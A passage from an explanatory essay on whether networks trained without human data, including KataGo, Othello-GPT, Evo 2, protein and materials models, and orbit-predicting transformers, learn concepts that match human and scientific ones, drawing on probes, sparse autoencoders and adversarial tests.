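| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
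| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The new attacks used rings of other sizes or with different arrangements of stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues report that people barely notice these differences and find all the positions easy to judge. The defended networks had learned to handle particular rings, but not rings in general.

The transformer's losses count against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, since a transformer can compare distant points directly. Wu's other reason is that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn about them. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu adds that ring fights vary enormously, and that what a network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them well enough.

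In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed such attacks among the known flaws of programs trained like AlphaZero. KataGo's self-play switched to transformers in August 2026. Its developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient, but their updates don't mention rings. The win rates from 2024 may not apply to these networks, but Tseng and colleagues' result suggests that switching to transformers would not by itself remove the weakness.

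### What people gave KataGo

KataGo is a less pure case of self-play than AlphaZero because its developers designed some of its inputs. One input marks stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a long chase across the board that beginners learn about. ELF OpenGo, another self-play program, often mishandled ladders. So if KataGo handles ladders well, that is poor evidence that self-play leads to the human concept.

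Another input marks moves that the superko rule forbids because they would recreate an earlier position. But Tseng and colleagues found a "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones and the superko rule then prevents it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps per move. Wu found that changing the superko rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. Supplying a human concept as an input evidently doesn't ensure that a network will use it where it matters.

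These inputs should make KataGo's concepts more like ours, so they are unlikely to explain the ring failure. Training on ring positions was also a form of human help, since people chose those positions after seeing the attack. The 2022 network is therefore the best evidence of what self-play produced without such correction.

### Agreement on ordinary positions

Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand games. Suppose a researcher checks one position from each of 100,000 games, and 100 of them contain such a ring. If KataGo is wrong about all 100 rings and right about everything else, it agrees with people on 99.9% of the positions. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can create such a ring in nearly every game.

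A high score on ordinary inputs thus shows that two concepts usually give the same answer on such inputs, but a deliberate search might still find cases where they differ. The chess probes, the odd-one-out tests and the comparisons of photographs with captions all measured agreement on inputs that nobody had chosen to expose a difference.

Commenters on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* disagreed about what this means for Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. One thought KataGo had found the natural concept of a living group but learned a flawed approximation of it. Another replied that if a flawed version is as easy to find as the correct one, it is unclear in what sense the correct one is natural. Wentworth had claimed the available concepts are approximately discrete, but KataGo seemed to have learned something "arbitrarily close to, and yet distinct from" the human concept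 of liberties.

The reply is a good objection to the claim that every capable learner will reach exactly the same concept. It is a weaker objection to the claim that learners reach similar concepts for common situations, because a liberty count that fails only on rings predicts almost all ordinary games correctly. How well a summary works depends partly on which cases come up, much as the link between herons and fog depended on who took the pictures.

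But rings are rare in human games too, and people judge them easily, perhaps because they learn the definition of a living group in words and can follow the stones around the ring, remembering where they started. If so, people and KataGo differ in how they learn and calculate, even though they play the same game.

### Othello-GPT and the colour of the discs

Othello players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour.

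In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5, and the network had to predict the next one. It never received the rules, a picture of the board or the colour of any disc. After training, its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers trained it without any games that began with C5, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

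Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time in every layer. Nonlinear probes, which can combine parts of the network's activity in more complicated ways, had an error rate as low as 1.7%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes worked if the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. The error rate of these probes was as low as 0.4%, compared with 25% for linear probes that used the colours.

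### One position in two codings

An Othello game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black moves first. If Black plays C5, this traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White can reply with C4, which traps the disc on D4 and turns it white. The table shows how both codings describe five squares.

| Square | Start, Black to move | After C5, White to move | After C4, Black to move |
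|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | Empty | Black, yours | Black, mine |
| D4 | Black, mine | Black, yours | White, yours |
| D5 | White, yours | Black, yours | Black, mine |
| E4 | White, yours | White, mine | White, yours |
| E5 | Black, mine | Black, yours | Black, mine |

E5 stays black throughout but changes from "mine" to "yours" and back. D5 turns black when Black plays C5, but it is "yours" before and after the move, because the turn passes to White as the disc flips.

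A short calculation shows why a linear probe can read one coding and not the other. For an occupied square, let r be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when r and t are equal, so

colour = r × t,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only calculate w₁r + w₂t + b and check whether the result is positive. For black discs, both w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b must be positive. Adding them gives 2b, so b must be positive. For white discs, both w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b must be negative, so b must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions, but a nonlinear probe can in effect multiply r by t.

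Labelling discs as black or white gives the same information as labelling them as the current player's or the opponent's, as long as one knows whose turn it is, but the two schemes group the discs differently. Two systems can therefore contain the same information and still have different concepts. A researcher who tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that Othello-GPT had no accurate record of the board, while nonlinear probes alone might have suggested that it sorted discs by colour.

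*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related concern that a nonlinear probe might compute the board state itself rather than read it from the network. The probe can't have done all of that computation here, because nonlinear probes on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT were wrong about 25% of the time. But it may have done the last step, converting "mine" and "yours" into colours.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, but add that this network's coding makes sense in hindsight. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that finding a legal move requires knowing only which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. Human players presumably think in those terms too, so the network's coding is closer to how people play than to the labels the researchers first chose. The coding seems to come from the rules,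 which treat both colours alike, and the network didn't need human games to learn it.

### A model of the board or many local rules

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its record of the board, Nanda and colleagues changed the network's activity so that a disc switched from "yours" to "mine". They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The change reduced the average from 2.72 errors per position to 0.10, so the record affects which moves the network predicts.

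Researchers disagree more about how the network calculates this record and whether it always needs it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and presents the results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board. Other work has found many separate rules. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one unit in Othello-GPT marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often correct, but the move to A4 may have been legal because of a different line, so other parts of the network would have to correct the mistakes.

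In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules automatically and found short ones that explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer. To test the rules, they switched off the units connected with a particular pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 0.8% of cases. The units therefore affect the moves their rules describe, but other parts of the network must contribute too.

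These findings are compatible, because many local rules could together produce an accurate record of the board. Nanda and colleagues also found that, in the second half of a game, the network often identified the legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable. The network may use shortcuts when few squares are empty. But altering its record of the board late in the game changed its predictions as expected, so it was still using the record.

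A person who knows Othello can apply one rule about trapped discs anywhere on the board. Othello-GPT seems to rely at least partly on separate rules for particular squares. It can match a person's reading of every disc while using a different method, and the two methods might give different answers in unusual positions.

### Is self-play to blame?

Tseng and colleagues found that transformers had the same weakness and suggested self-play as a likely cause. A program that always plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may never explore certain positions. But they note that image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them, and most of those models learned from human-made data. *Position* (2025) describes a long cycle in which researchers propose defences for such models and others break them. So KataGo's failure under deliberate search doesn't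 show that a lack of human data caused it.

Chess allows a closer comparison, because researchers can train the same network on different kinds of game. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, did this with random games, games by chess engines and games by people. They then played White against each network, always making legal moves, and tried to get it to make an illegal one. None was reliable. A network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the legal moves to which the network gave the highest probability, and in 97% when White tried to provoke an illegal move.

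A network trained on 16 million human games also made illegal moves in 29% of games when White played the moves the network considered most likely. Training on human games had not fully taught it the rules. Balogh and Jelasity also found that, unlike in Othello-GPT, the board positions their probes could read had no causal effect on most of the networks' moves. Their probes read only the last layer, so they may have missed a representation of the board in an earlier layer that the networks used.

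Learning from human text doesn't guarantee a good grasp of liberties either. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a language model could recognise atari, which is when a group has only one liberty left. The model was less accurate for larger groups, even though the positions weren't designed to mislead it.

Researchers could test whether human data would prevent the ring failure by training one Go network on human games and another of the same design by self-play, then searching equally hard for failures in both. Tseng and colleagues mention a network that learned by imitating existing games and was still vulnerable to rings, though less so than a convolutional network of similar size. This hints that self-play is not the only cause. But networks of this kind learned partly from games by other Go programs, so this one may have copied those programs' mistakes.

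No one has searched for weaknesses in human players as thoroughly as in KataGo. The ring attacker could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as necessary, but nobody can play thousands of games against a Go professional who never learns from them. People judge rings correctly, but they may misjudge other positions that no one has found.

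## Models trained on genomes, proteins and materials

Unlike board games, genomes are not a human invention. If a network trained on DNA represents the same things as biologists do, it probably didn't learn them from human text or photographs. The same argument applies to proteins and crystals, but it is weakened by the fact that biologists and chemists strongly influenced what these networks received.

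### Predicting bases and amino acids

DNA is a chain of four kinds of base, written A, C, G and T. In 2025, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, introduced a network that predicts the next base in a sequence. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion bases, from organisms as different as bacteria, plants and people. If p is the probability that the network gives to the base that actually comes next, training reduces the average of

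−log₂ p.

A network that has learned nothing about the genome gives each base a probability of 1/4, so encoding a base takes 2 bits. If the network gives the correct base a probability of 0.7, encoding it takes only about 0.5 bits. Training therefore favours anything that allows a shorter description of the genome, which is Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real.

Genes contain many such patterns. Cells read a gene three bases at a time, and each group of three, called a codon, usually specifies one amino acid, the building block of proteins. GGA, GGC, GGG and GGT all specify glycine, so changing the third base doesn't affect the protein, but changing either of the first two does. Natural selection removes many harmful mutations, so the first two bases tend to vary less than the third. To use this regularity, a network has to identify where a gene is and each base's position in its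 codon. Evo 2 evidently does this, because mutations in the codon that starts a gene changed its predictions most, and mutations in third bases changed them less than mutations in the other two.

Protein models work similarly, but with 20 amino acids. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* explains that many of them learn by filling in amino acids that researchers have hidden at random. This can teach a network about three-dimensional shape, because two amino acids that are far apart in the chain may touch once the protein folds, and a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, reports that up to 63% of the strongest connections between positions in protein transformers join amino acids close together in the folded protein, compared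 with 1.3% by chance. It adds that this correlation doesn't prove that the networks use structure to make their predictions.

### Splitting activity into features

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder breaks down a network's activity without a concept chosen in advance. It is a second network that receives the activity x and calculates

f = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. The function σ keeps the largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero, so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activity from a few features out of a large set. In the version of Evo 2 that the researchers examined, the activity at each base consists of 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, of which about 64 were active at a time.

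People still decide which parts of a model to study. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* concentrates on layer 26 of 32 because it had the most interesting biological features on an initial inspection.

### Exons, protein shapes and viral DNA

In animals and plants, a cell copies a gene into RNA, cuts out stretches called introns and joins the remaining stretches, called exons. Brixi and colleagues looked for features that match these parts by comparing each feature's activity with the standard annotations of human chromosome 1. If fᵢ is the feature's activity at base i, and mᵢ is 1 inside the chosen kind of region and 0 outside it, the score is

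Σ fᵢ(4mᵢ − 3).

Activity outside the region lowers a feature's score three times as much as activity inside raises it, so a feature that is active everywhere scores badly. The researchers looked at the features that scored well most often in 50 segments and picked by eye one each for coding regions, introns, exon starts and exon ends. They then tested these four features on 1,000 human genes.

The researchers counted the first 25 bases of an exon as its start because the feature tended to be active there. Matching the definition to the feature raises its score, though a delay is reasonable because the network reads in one direction and may need several bases to recognise an exon. The feature for the ends of exons is more impressive because it is active on the last base, before the network has read any of the intron.

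The features also marked exons and introns in a woolly mammoth gene, although Evo 2 had not trained on mammoth DNA. This is a weak test of generalisation because Evo 2 had trained on the genome of the African elephant, a close relative, and the researchers used elephant genes to locate the mammoth's exons.

Other features corresponded to the shapes of proteins. Parts of a protein chain coil into helices or line up as flat sheets. Brixi and colleagues found one feature for helices and another for sheets by correlating feature activity along the genes of the bacterium *E. coli* with the predicted structures of the proteins those genes encode. Since Evo 2 was given only DNA, it must have learned traces of these shapes from the order of the bases.

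A feature for viral DNA shows how a short label can mislead. Some viruses insert their DNA into bacterial genomes, and this inserted DNA is called a prophage. The feature was active on known prophages and on CRISPR spacers, which are pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between identical repeats as a defence. The feature stayed active when the researchers scrambled the spacers, but its pattern disappeared when they replaced the repeats with varying scrambled sequences. Here the feature was responding to the arrangement around the viral DNA rather than to the viral DNA itself. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, found that the feature worked cleanly in some genomes and poorly in others. Its average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier that used Evo 2.

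*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports a broader test, with 55 evaluations based on annotations of the human genome. Autoencoder features were easier to interpret than Evo 2's raw activity in 42 of them, and in 26 of those 42 they matched the annotation well. The autoencoder recovered human genomic features better when its own training data included several species and longer sequences, so a missing feature may reflect the autoencoder rather than Evo 2.

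### Matching a protein model with a database

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) measured how much of a model's activity matches what biologists already know. They trained autoencoders on each of the six layers of a small version of ESM-2, a protein model from Meta. They then compared over 10,000 features per layer with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. The concepts included binding sites, structural patterns and functional regions.

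The comparison used the F1 score. If P is the fraction of a feature's active positions that have the annotation, and R is the fraction of the annotation that the feature finds, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Simon and Zou changed how they calculated R, counting a region as found if a feature is active anywhere inside it. Under the original method, one feature was active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase region, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It was never active outside these regions, so P was 1, but R was only 0.011 and F1 about 0.02. The change raised both R and F1 to 1. This is fair to a feature that picks out one important part of a region, but a high score doesn't show that the feature covers the same amino acids as the biologists' concept.

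They counted a match if F1 was above 0.5 both on the proteins used to select features and on proteins set aside for testing.

| What they compared with Swiss-Prot | Matches per layer | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Single units of ESM-2 | At most 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features | At most 2,548 | 143 |
| Autoencoder features after shuffling ESM-2's weights | 0 | 0 |

The shuffled network still produced hundreds of features for individual amino acids, which are present in the input, but none for the biological concepts. The design of the network and the autoencoder therefore can't explain the matches by themselves.

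About two thirds of the 433 concepts had no match, and Swiss-Prot concepts described fewer than 20% of the features. Some of the rest may be products of the autoencoder, and others may be real patterns missing from the database. Simon and Zou identified one unlabelled group as features for glycosyltransferases, a known family of enzymes. Databases are also far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a major collection of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries in 2025, partly because finding the patterns by experiment is slow.

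*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 labelled all 16,384 features of a newer protein model, including 2,984 as binding sites and 3,096 as structural motifs. But GPT-5 learned its biology from human writing and will tend to describe a feature in existing terms, so a complete set of labels is not evidence that every feature matches a concept biologists already had. Simon and Zou handled this better by having Claude predict from its descriptions how active a feature would be on other proteins, then checking the predictions.

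### Evolutionary relationships in Evo 2

In August 2025, Goodfire reported that Evo 2 represents closely related bacteria more similarly than distant ones. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) tried to reproduce this with 2,458 species. For each species, it averaged Evo 2's activity over stretches covering about 5% of the genome. It then compared distances between species in Evo 2's representations with distances on an established evolutionary tree.

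| How they measured distance in Evo 2 | Correlation in Goodfire's work | Correlation in the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Directly between two species | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| In short steps from neighbour to neighbour | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| After a projection trained to fit the tree | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The reproduction showed the same general pattern, but a much weaker one. The gap in the last row is larger than it appears, because Goodfire tested the projection on groups of species left out of its training, while the reproduction tested it on the training species, which should be easier. The researchers who ran the reproduction had less than a week, and they suspect that their choice of species was the main reason for the weaker result.

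Even a high correlation would not show that Evo 2 represents ancestry, because related bacteria often have similar proportions of G and C in their DNA. A network that tracked only these proportions would also place many relatives close together. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that existing protein models consistently fail to recover evolutionary trees, although they predict hidden amino acids well.

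In the later part of Evo 2's training, Brixi and colleagues also added tags to many of the sequences, giving the organism's full classification from domain to species. The network wasn't trained to predict these tags, but it could use them to predict the bases that followed. Connecting biologists' groups with patterns in DNA could therefore improve its predictions.

### What biologists added to the DNA

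Biologists' knowledge of genes shaped the sequences used to train Evo 2, although Brixi and colleagues write that the model learns "from DNA sequence alone". In the main stage of training, 53% of the data came from regions that existing annotations identified as genes or their RNA copies.

- Regions around exons (35%). The researchers took the DNA within 5,000 bases of each annotated exon.
- RNA copies of genes (9%). These were mostly sequences with the introns already removed.
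- Extended RNA copies (9%). These included 32 extra bases around each exon, and a special symbol joined the pieces.

The last of these is directly relevant to the exon features, because the symbol marked where one piece ended and the next began. For part of the training, lower-case letters also marked repetitive DNA. These annotations are a weaker form of the labels in an image dataset.

Another experiment suggests that Evo 2 did not depend on them entirely. Brixi and colleagues trained a second version mostly on whole genomes, without the regions around exons or the extended copies. They tested how well each version recognised mutations that disrupt the cutting and joining of RNA, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second version scored 0.791 and the standard one scored 0.826, so the second version kept most of the ability. However, 9% of its training data still consisted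 of RNA copies with the introns removed. A network trained only on unedited genomes would be a clearer test.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) comes closer to this with HyenaDNA, a small network trained on the human reference genome. The paper matched HyenaDNA's features with known sites where proteins attach to DNA to control genes. But people still chose the species, and a network trained on one genome can't compare it with the genomes of other species.

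The choice of which organisms to include in training data can have large effects. For safety, Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from Evo 2's training data. The model's predictions then showed no correlation with the measured effects of mutations in human viruses. Sequences meant to be excluded can also remain in the data by accident. *Decode-gLM* found a feature for a piece of viral DNA, the CMV enhancer, in another genomic model, whose training data was supposed to contain no viral genomes. The researchers traced the feature to contamination in the reference databases. Laboratories often use this enhancer to switch on genes, so human activity may have introduced the contamination.

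### Fifty-nine models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for agreement among 59 models, using two datasets of molecules (QM9 and OMol25), two of materials (OMat24 and sAlex) and one of proteins. Some models received the three-dimensional positions of atoms. Others received protein sequences, protein structures or SMILES, which writes a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO).

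The study's main measure combines CKA with the neighbour score. It compares similarities only between items that are near neighbours in both models, and ranges from 0 to 1. On small molecules, models that read text strings and models that received atomic positions were more similar to each other than any pair of image and language models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Protein sequence models and protein structure models scored nearly twice as high as the most similar of these molecular pairs.

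The agreement across inputs makes sense because the molecules in QM9 are small and close to their most stable shape, so a molecule's SMILES string nearly determines the positions of its atoms. Strings and atomic positions come much closer than photographs and captions to the one-to-one match that the Platonic theorem assumes. General language models such as DeepSeek R1 also resembled the chemical models when given SMILES strings, but a string already lists the atoms and their connections, so part of this similarity may come from the input.

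Materials models that predicted energy more accurately were also more similar to the best one, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues infer that the models are learning "a common underlying representation of physical reality". Their list of training data suggests a more modest explanation, that the models may be similar because they learned from the same data. The test used materials from OMat24, which UMA and more than a dozen other models had trained on. That training gave these models an advantage in predicting the energies and could also have made them more similar to UMA. Similarly, nine of the 11 entries for protein models list UniRef50, a large collection of sequences, as training data. ESM3 and ProstT5 had also learned from both sequences and structures, which could raise the similarity between the two kinds of input.

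Most of the materials models also share a theory. They learned from energies and forces that researchers had calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method for applying quantum mechanics to many electrons. Nearly all the calculations used versions of one approximation, called PBE. If PBE gets a material wrong, models trained on its results can agree on the wrong answer. People designed these calculations to match experiments, so the results contain information about the world as well as the theory's errors.

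MACE-OFF predicted energies in QM9 well, but its representation had little in common with those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, and it did do worse than the Orb V3 models on a broader test. But it was also trained on different molecules with a different approximation, which could explain the difference.

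### Inputs unlike the training data

If the models had learned a general representation of matter, they should still agree on unfamiliar structures and perform well on them. Edamadaka and colleagues tested this with OMol25, whose large molecules are unlike anything most of the materials models had trained on. They used a measure called information imbalance, which is roughly

Δ(A→B) = (2/N) × average rank in B of each item's nearest neighbour in A,

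where N is the number of items and rank 1 is the nearest. If A's neighbours are also neighbours in B, the result is close to 0. If they are unrelated, their average rank is about N/2 and the result is about 1.

| Inputs | Weaker models | Models are most alike if they share |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar materials (OMat24) | Represent different information | Training data |
| Unfamiliar molecules (OMol25) | Represent nearly the same, incomplete information | Network design |

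On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models performed poorly and became more alike by this measure. They had lost many of the distinctions that matter for these molecules, and the information that remained depended mostly on the models' design. As in *Convergence Without Understanding*, high similarity accompanied failure, so similarity is poor evidence of a shared model of reality unless the models also perform well.

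On familiar materials, how alike two models were depended more on their training data than on their design. Two networks of different designs trained on OMat24 were more alike than two networks of the same design trained on different datasets. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that models do not yet have a universal representation of matter. Their results fit the view that models converge on whatever produced their shared data, which here includes both physics and a particular set of simulations.

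### Scientific concepts and everyday concepts

The matches with exons and protein structure are better evidence for divisions that exist in nature than the comparisons of photographs and captions. Biologists discovered introns in 1977, and most people have no everyday concept of them. The boundary between an exon and an intron also has a role in the cell, regardless of human concepts, because the cell cuts the RNA there. Annotations helped Evo 2 find these boundaries, but biologists had based those annotations on evidence about what cells do.

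Some biological concepts have less clear boundaries. Cells can splice the same RNA in different ways, so a stretch that is an exon in one tissue may be removed in another. A prophage can decay until little of the virus remains. Annotations label such cases yes or no, so a model feature that matches the labels well may reflect the database's conventions rather than a sharp boundary in nature.

Chemical elements have sharper boundaries, but the materials models did not discover them, because their inputs already label each atom by element, just as AlphaZero's input separated bishops from knights. SMILES also represents molecules by their bonds, which chemists had already identified as important. Agreement about how atoms behave together is therefore more informative than agreement about which atoms are present.

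None of these results shows that a network without human data would share our everyday concepts. As Quine expected, scientific standards of similarity can depart from everyday ones, so a network that agrees with biologists may disagree with ordinary speakers. For example, lungfish are more closely related to cows than to salmon, but most people would group them with salmon because both have fins and live in water. Researchers could train a network on animal genomes without classification tags and check where it places lungfish. If it followed ancestry, it would put them closer to cows, which would match biologists' classification but not the everyday concept of a fish.

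## Models that predict orbits and pendulums

The data for the genome and materials models came with some human concepts, such as annotated genes and labelled atoms. In mechanics, researchers can avoid this by training a network to predict what happens next from only the positions or a video of moving objects. Physicists describe the same motion with variables such as velocity, force and energy. If these variables follow divisions in nature, we might expect a network that predicts motion well to represent them too.

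### Mars as seen from Earth

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) introduced SciNet, a network modelled on how a physicist works. One part compresses observations into a few numbers, and another makes predictions from those numbers alone. In one experiment, the researchers simulated 3,665 weekly observations, with Earth and Mars on circular orbits. SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and predicted both for up to 50 weeks, with a typical error below 0.4% of a full circle. The two numbers it stored were combinations of the directions of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

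The narrow bottleneck doesn't explain this by itself. SciNet received two numbers and could store two, so it had room to keep the original directions. The more important restriction was on how the stored numbers could change. From one week to the next, SciNet could only add a constant to each of them:

r(t + 1) = r(t) + b.

With circular orbits, Mars moves 3.7 degrees a week as seen from the Sun. As seen from Earth, it moves forward by 4.9 degrees a week when it is on the far side of the Sun, but backward by 2.5 degrees a week when Earth overtakes it. No constant rate can describe both, so SciNet had to store quantities that change steadily. The directions of Earth and Mars from the Sun change steadily, and so do their sum (10.6 degrees a week) and difference (3.2 degrees a week), so SciNet could store combinations of the directions instead of the directions themselves.

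Iten and colleagues compare the result to Copernicus's conclusion that the Sun is at the centre, but SciNet's variables also fit Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and Mars circles the Sun. Both systems give exactly the same angles.

The restriction also suited the simulation, but Mars's real orbit is an ellipse, so even its direction from the Sun changes at a varying rate. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the experiment with another network and also found combinations of the two angles. It points out that SciNet's result assumes steady change. Iten and colleagues acknowledge this and call the standard for a good representation "a choice we have to make".

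The width of the bottleneck mattered more in another of their experiments, in which a free particle hits a particle on a rotating rod. SciNet compressed 30 numbers about the motion before the collision into one. It then received the free particle's path after the collision and had to predict the other particle's position. The number it stored was the total angular momentum, which the collision leaves unchanged. The researchers had chosen a prediction task that requires no other information about the earlier motion.

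### Four variables for a double pendulum

A double pendulum has a second arm hanging from the end of the first. Textbooks describe its state with four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to find such variables from video in which each frame is 49,152 numbers.

They trained a network to compress two consecutive frames and predict the next two. They then counted neighbouring points in the compressed activity to estimate how many independent variables it contained. If points lie along a line, the number within a small distance r of any point grows in proportion to r. On a surface it grows as r², and with d independent variables it grows as rᵈ.

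For the double pendulum, the estimated number of variables was 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), the researchers' own school. Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, in this case four, because positions and velocities come in pairs. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given five, so the count itself depended partly on an assumption from physics.

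A second network then compressed the activity into four variables. Two of them loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but nothing matched well. Each time they restarted the program, it produced the same number of variables but different ones.

The learned variables still contained much of the textbook information. When Chen and colleagues trained a small network to convert them into the textbook variables, its errors were about 10 degrees for each angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the angular velocities. These errors may have occurred because the learned variables lacked some information or because the conversion was hard to learn.

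### Why many sets of variables predict equally well

Suppose that the variables s determine what happens next through a rule s′ = F(s). If we recode them as u = g(s), in a way that we can reverse, then

u′ = g(F(g⁻¹(u))).

We can convert u back to s, apply the old rule and convert the result to u, so the new variables predict exactly as well as the old ones.

A pendulum making small swings has position x and velocity v. In suitable units, a quarter of a full swing changes (x, v) into (v, −x). The table describes this motion in three ways.

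| Variables | Now | A quarter-swing later | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and v | 1, 2 | 2, −1 | x′ = v, v′ = −x |
| u = x + v and w = x − v | 3, −1 | 1, 3 | u′ = −w, w′ = u |
| p = x and q = v + x³ | 1, 3 | 2, 7 | p′ = q − p³, q′ = (q − p³)³ − p |

We can't tell which description is right by watching the pendulum, because all three predict the same motion. A preference for short rules counts against p and q, but it doesn't help us choose between the other two pairs. Othello-GPT's coding of the discs as "mine" and "yours" was a similar case.

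This also limits what Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis can establish. If a summary f(X) contains all the information in X that is relevant to things far away, so does any reversible recoding of it. The hypothesis may therefore predict which information a learner needs, but not which variables the learner will use to represent it.

Researchers can narrow the choice of variables, for example by requiring them to change smoothly. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) reports that the learned variables were highly disorganised without this constraint. In *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), variables that stayed continuous over time looked more like human ones, but still did not correspond directly to the standard quantities.

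### An orbit model without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. The model received the positions of the star and planets and learned to predict their next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets don't move.

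To see whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force, using 9,000 systems of two bodies. They then took its predictions for five samples of other systems, which they call galaxies, and used symbolic regression to search for formulas that fit those predictions. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

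| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three leave out distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true state of each system and had it predict the force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on those predictions recovered the correct law in all five samples.

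Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same retrained network, and symbolic regression returns a formula even if the predictions follow no simple law. So although the table is good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, it is weak evidence that the network used five different laws.

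A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so a network that predicts positions gains little accuracy by representing it, but the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but the resulting formula, m₁/exp(r), was still wrong.

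### Testing inductive bias

A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the data. Vafa and colleagues argue that a network which has learned Newton's mechanics should prefer patterns that depend on the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They tested this in three steps:

1. They created 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, in which the correct output was a simple function of the state.
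2. They trained a separate copy of the orbit network on each dataset.
3. They compared the copies' answers on new inputs.

If the network relies on the state, two inputs with nearly the same state should receive similar answers from every copy. For inputs i and j, the measure is

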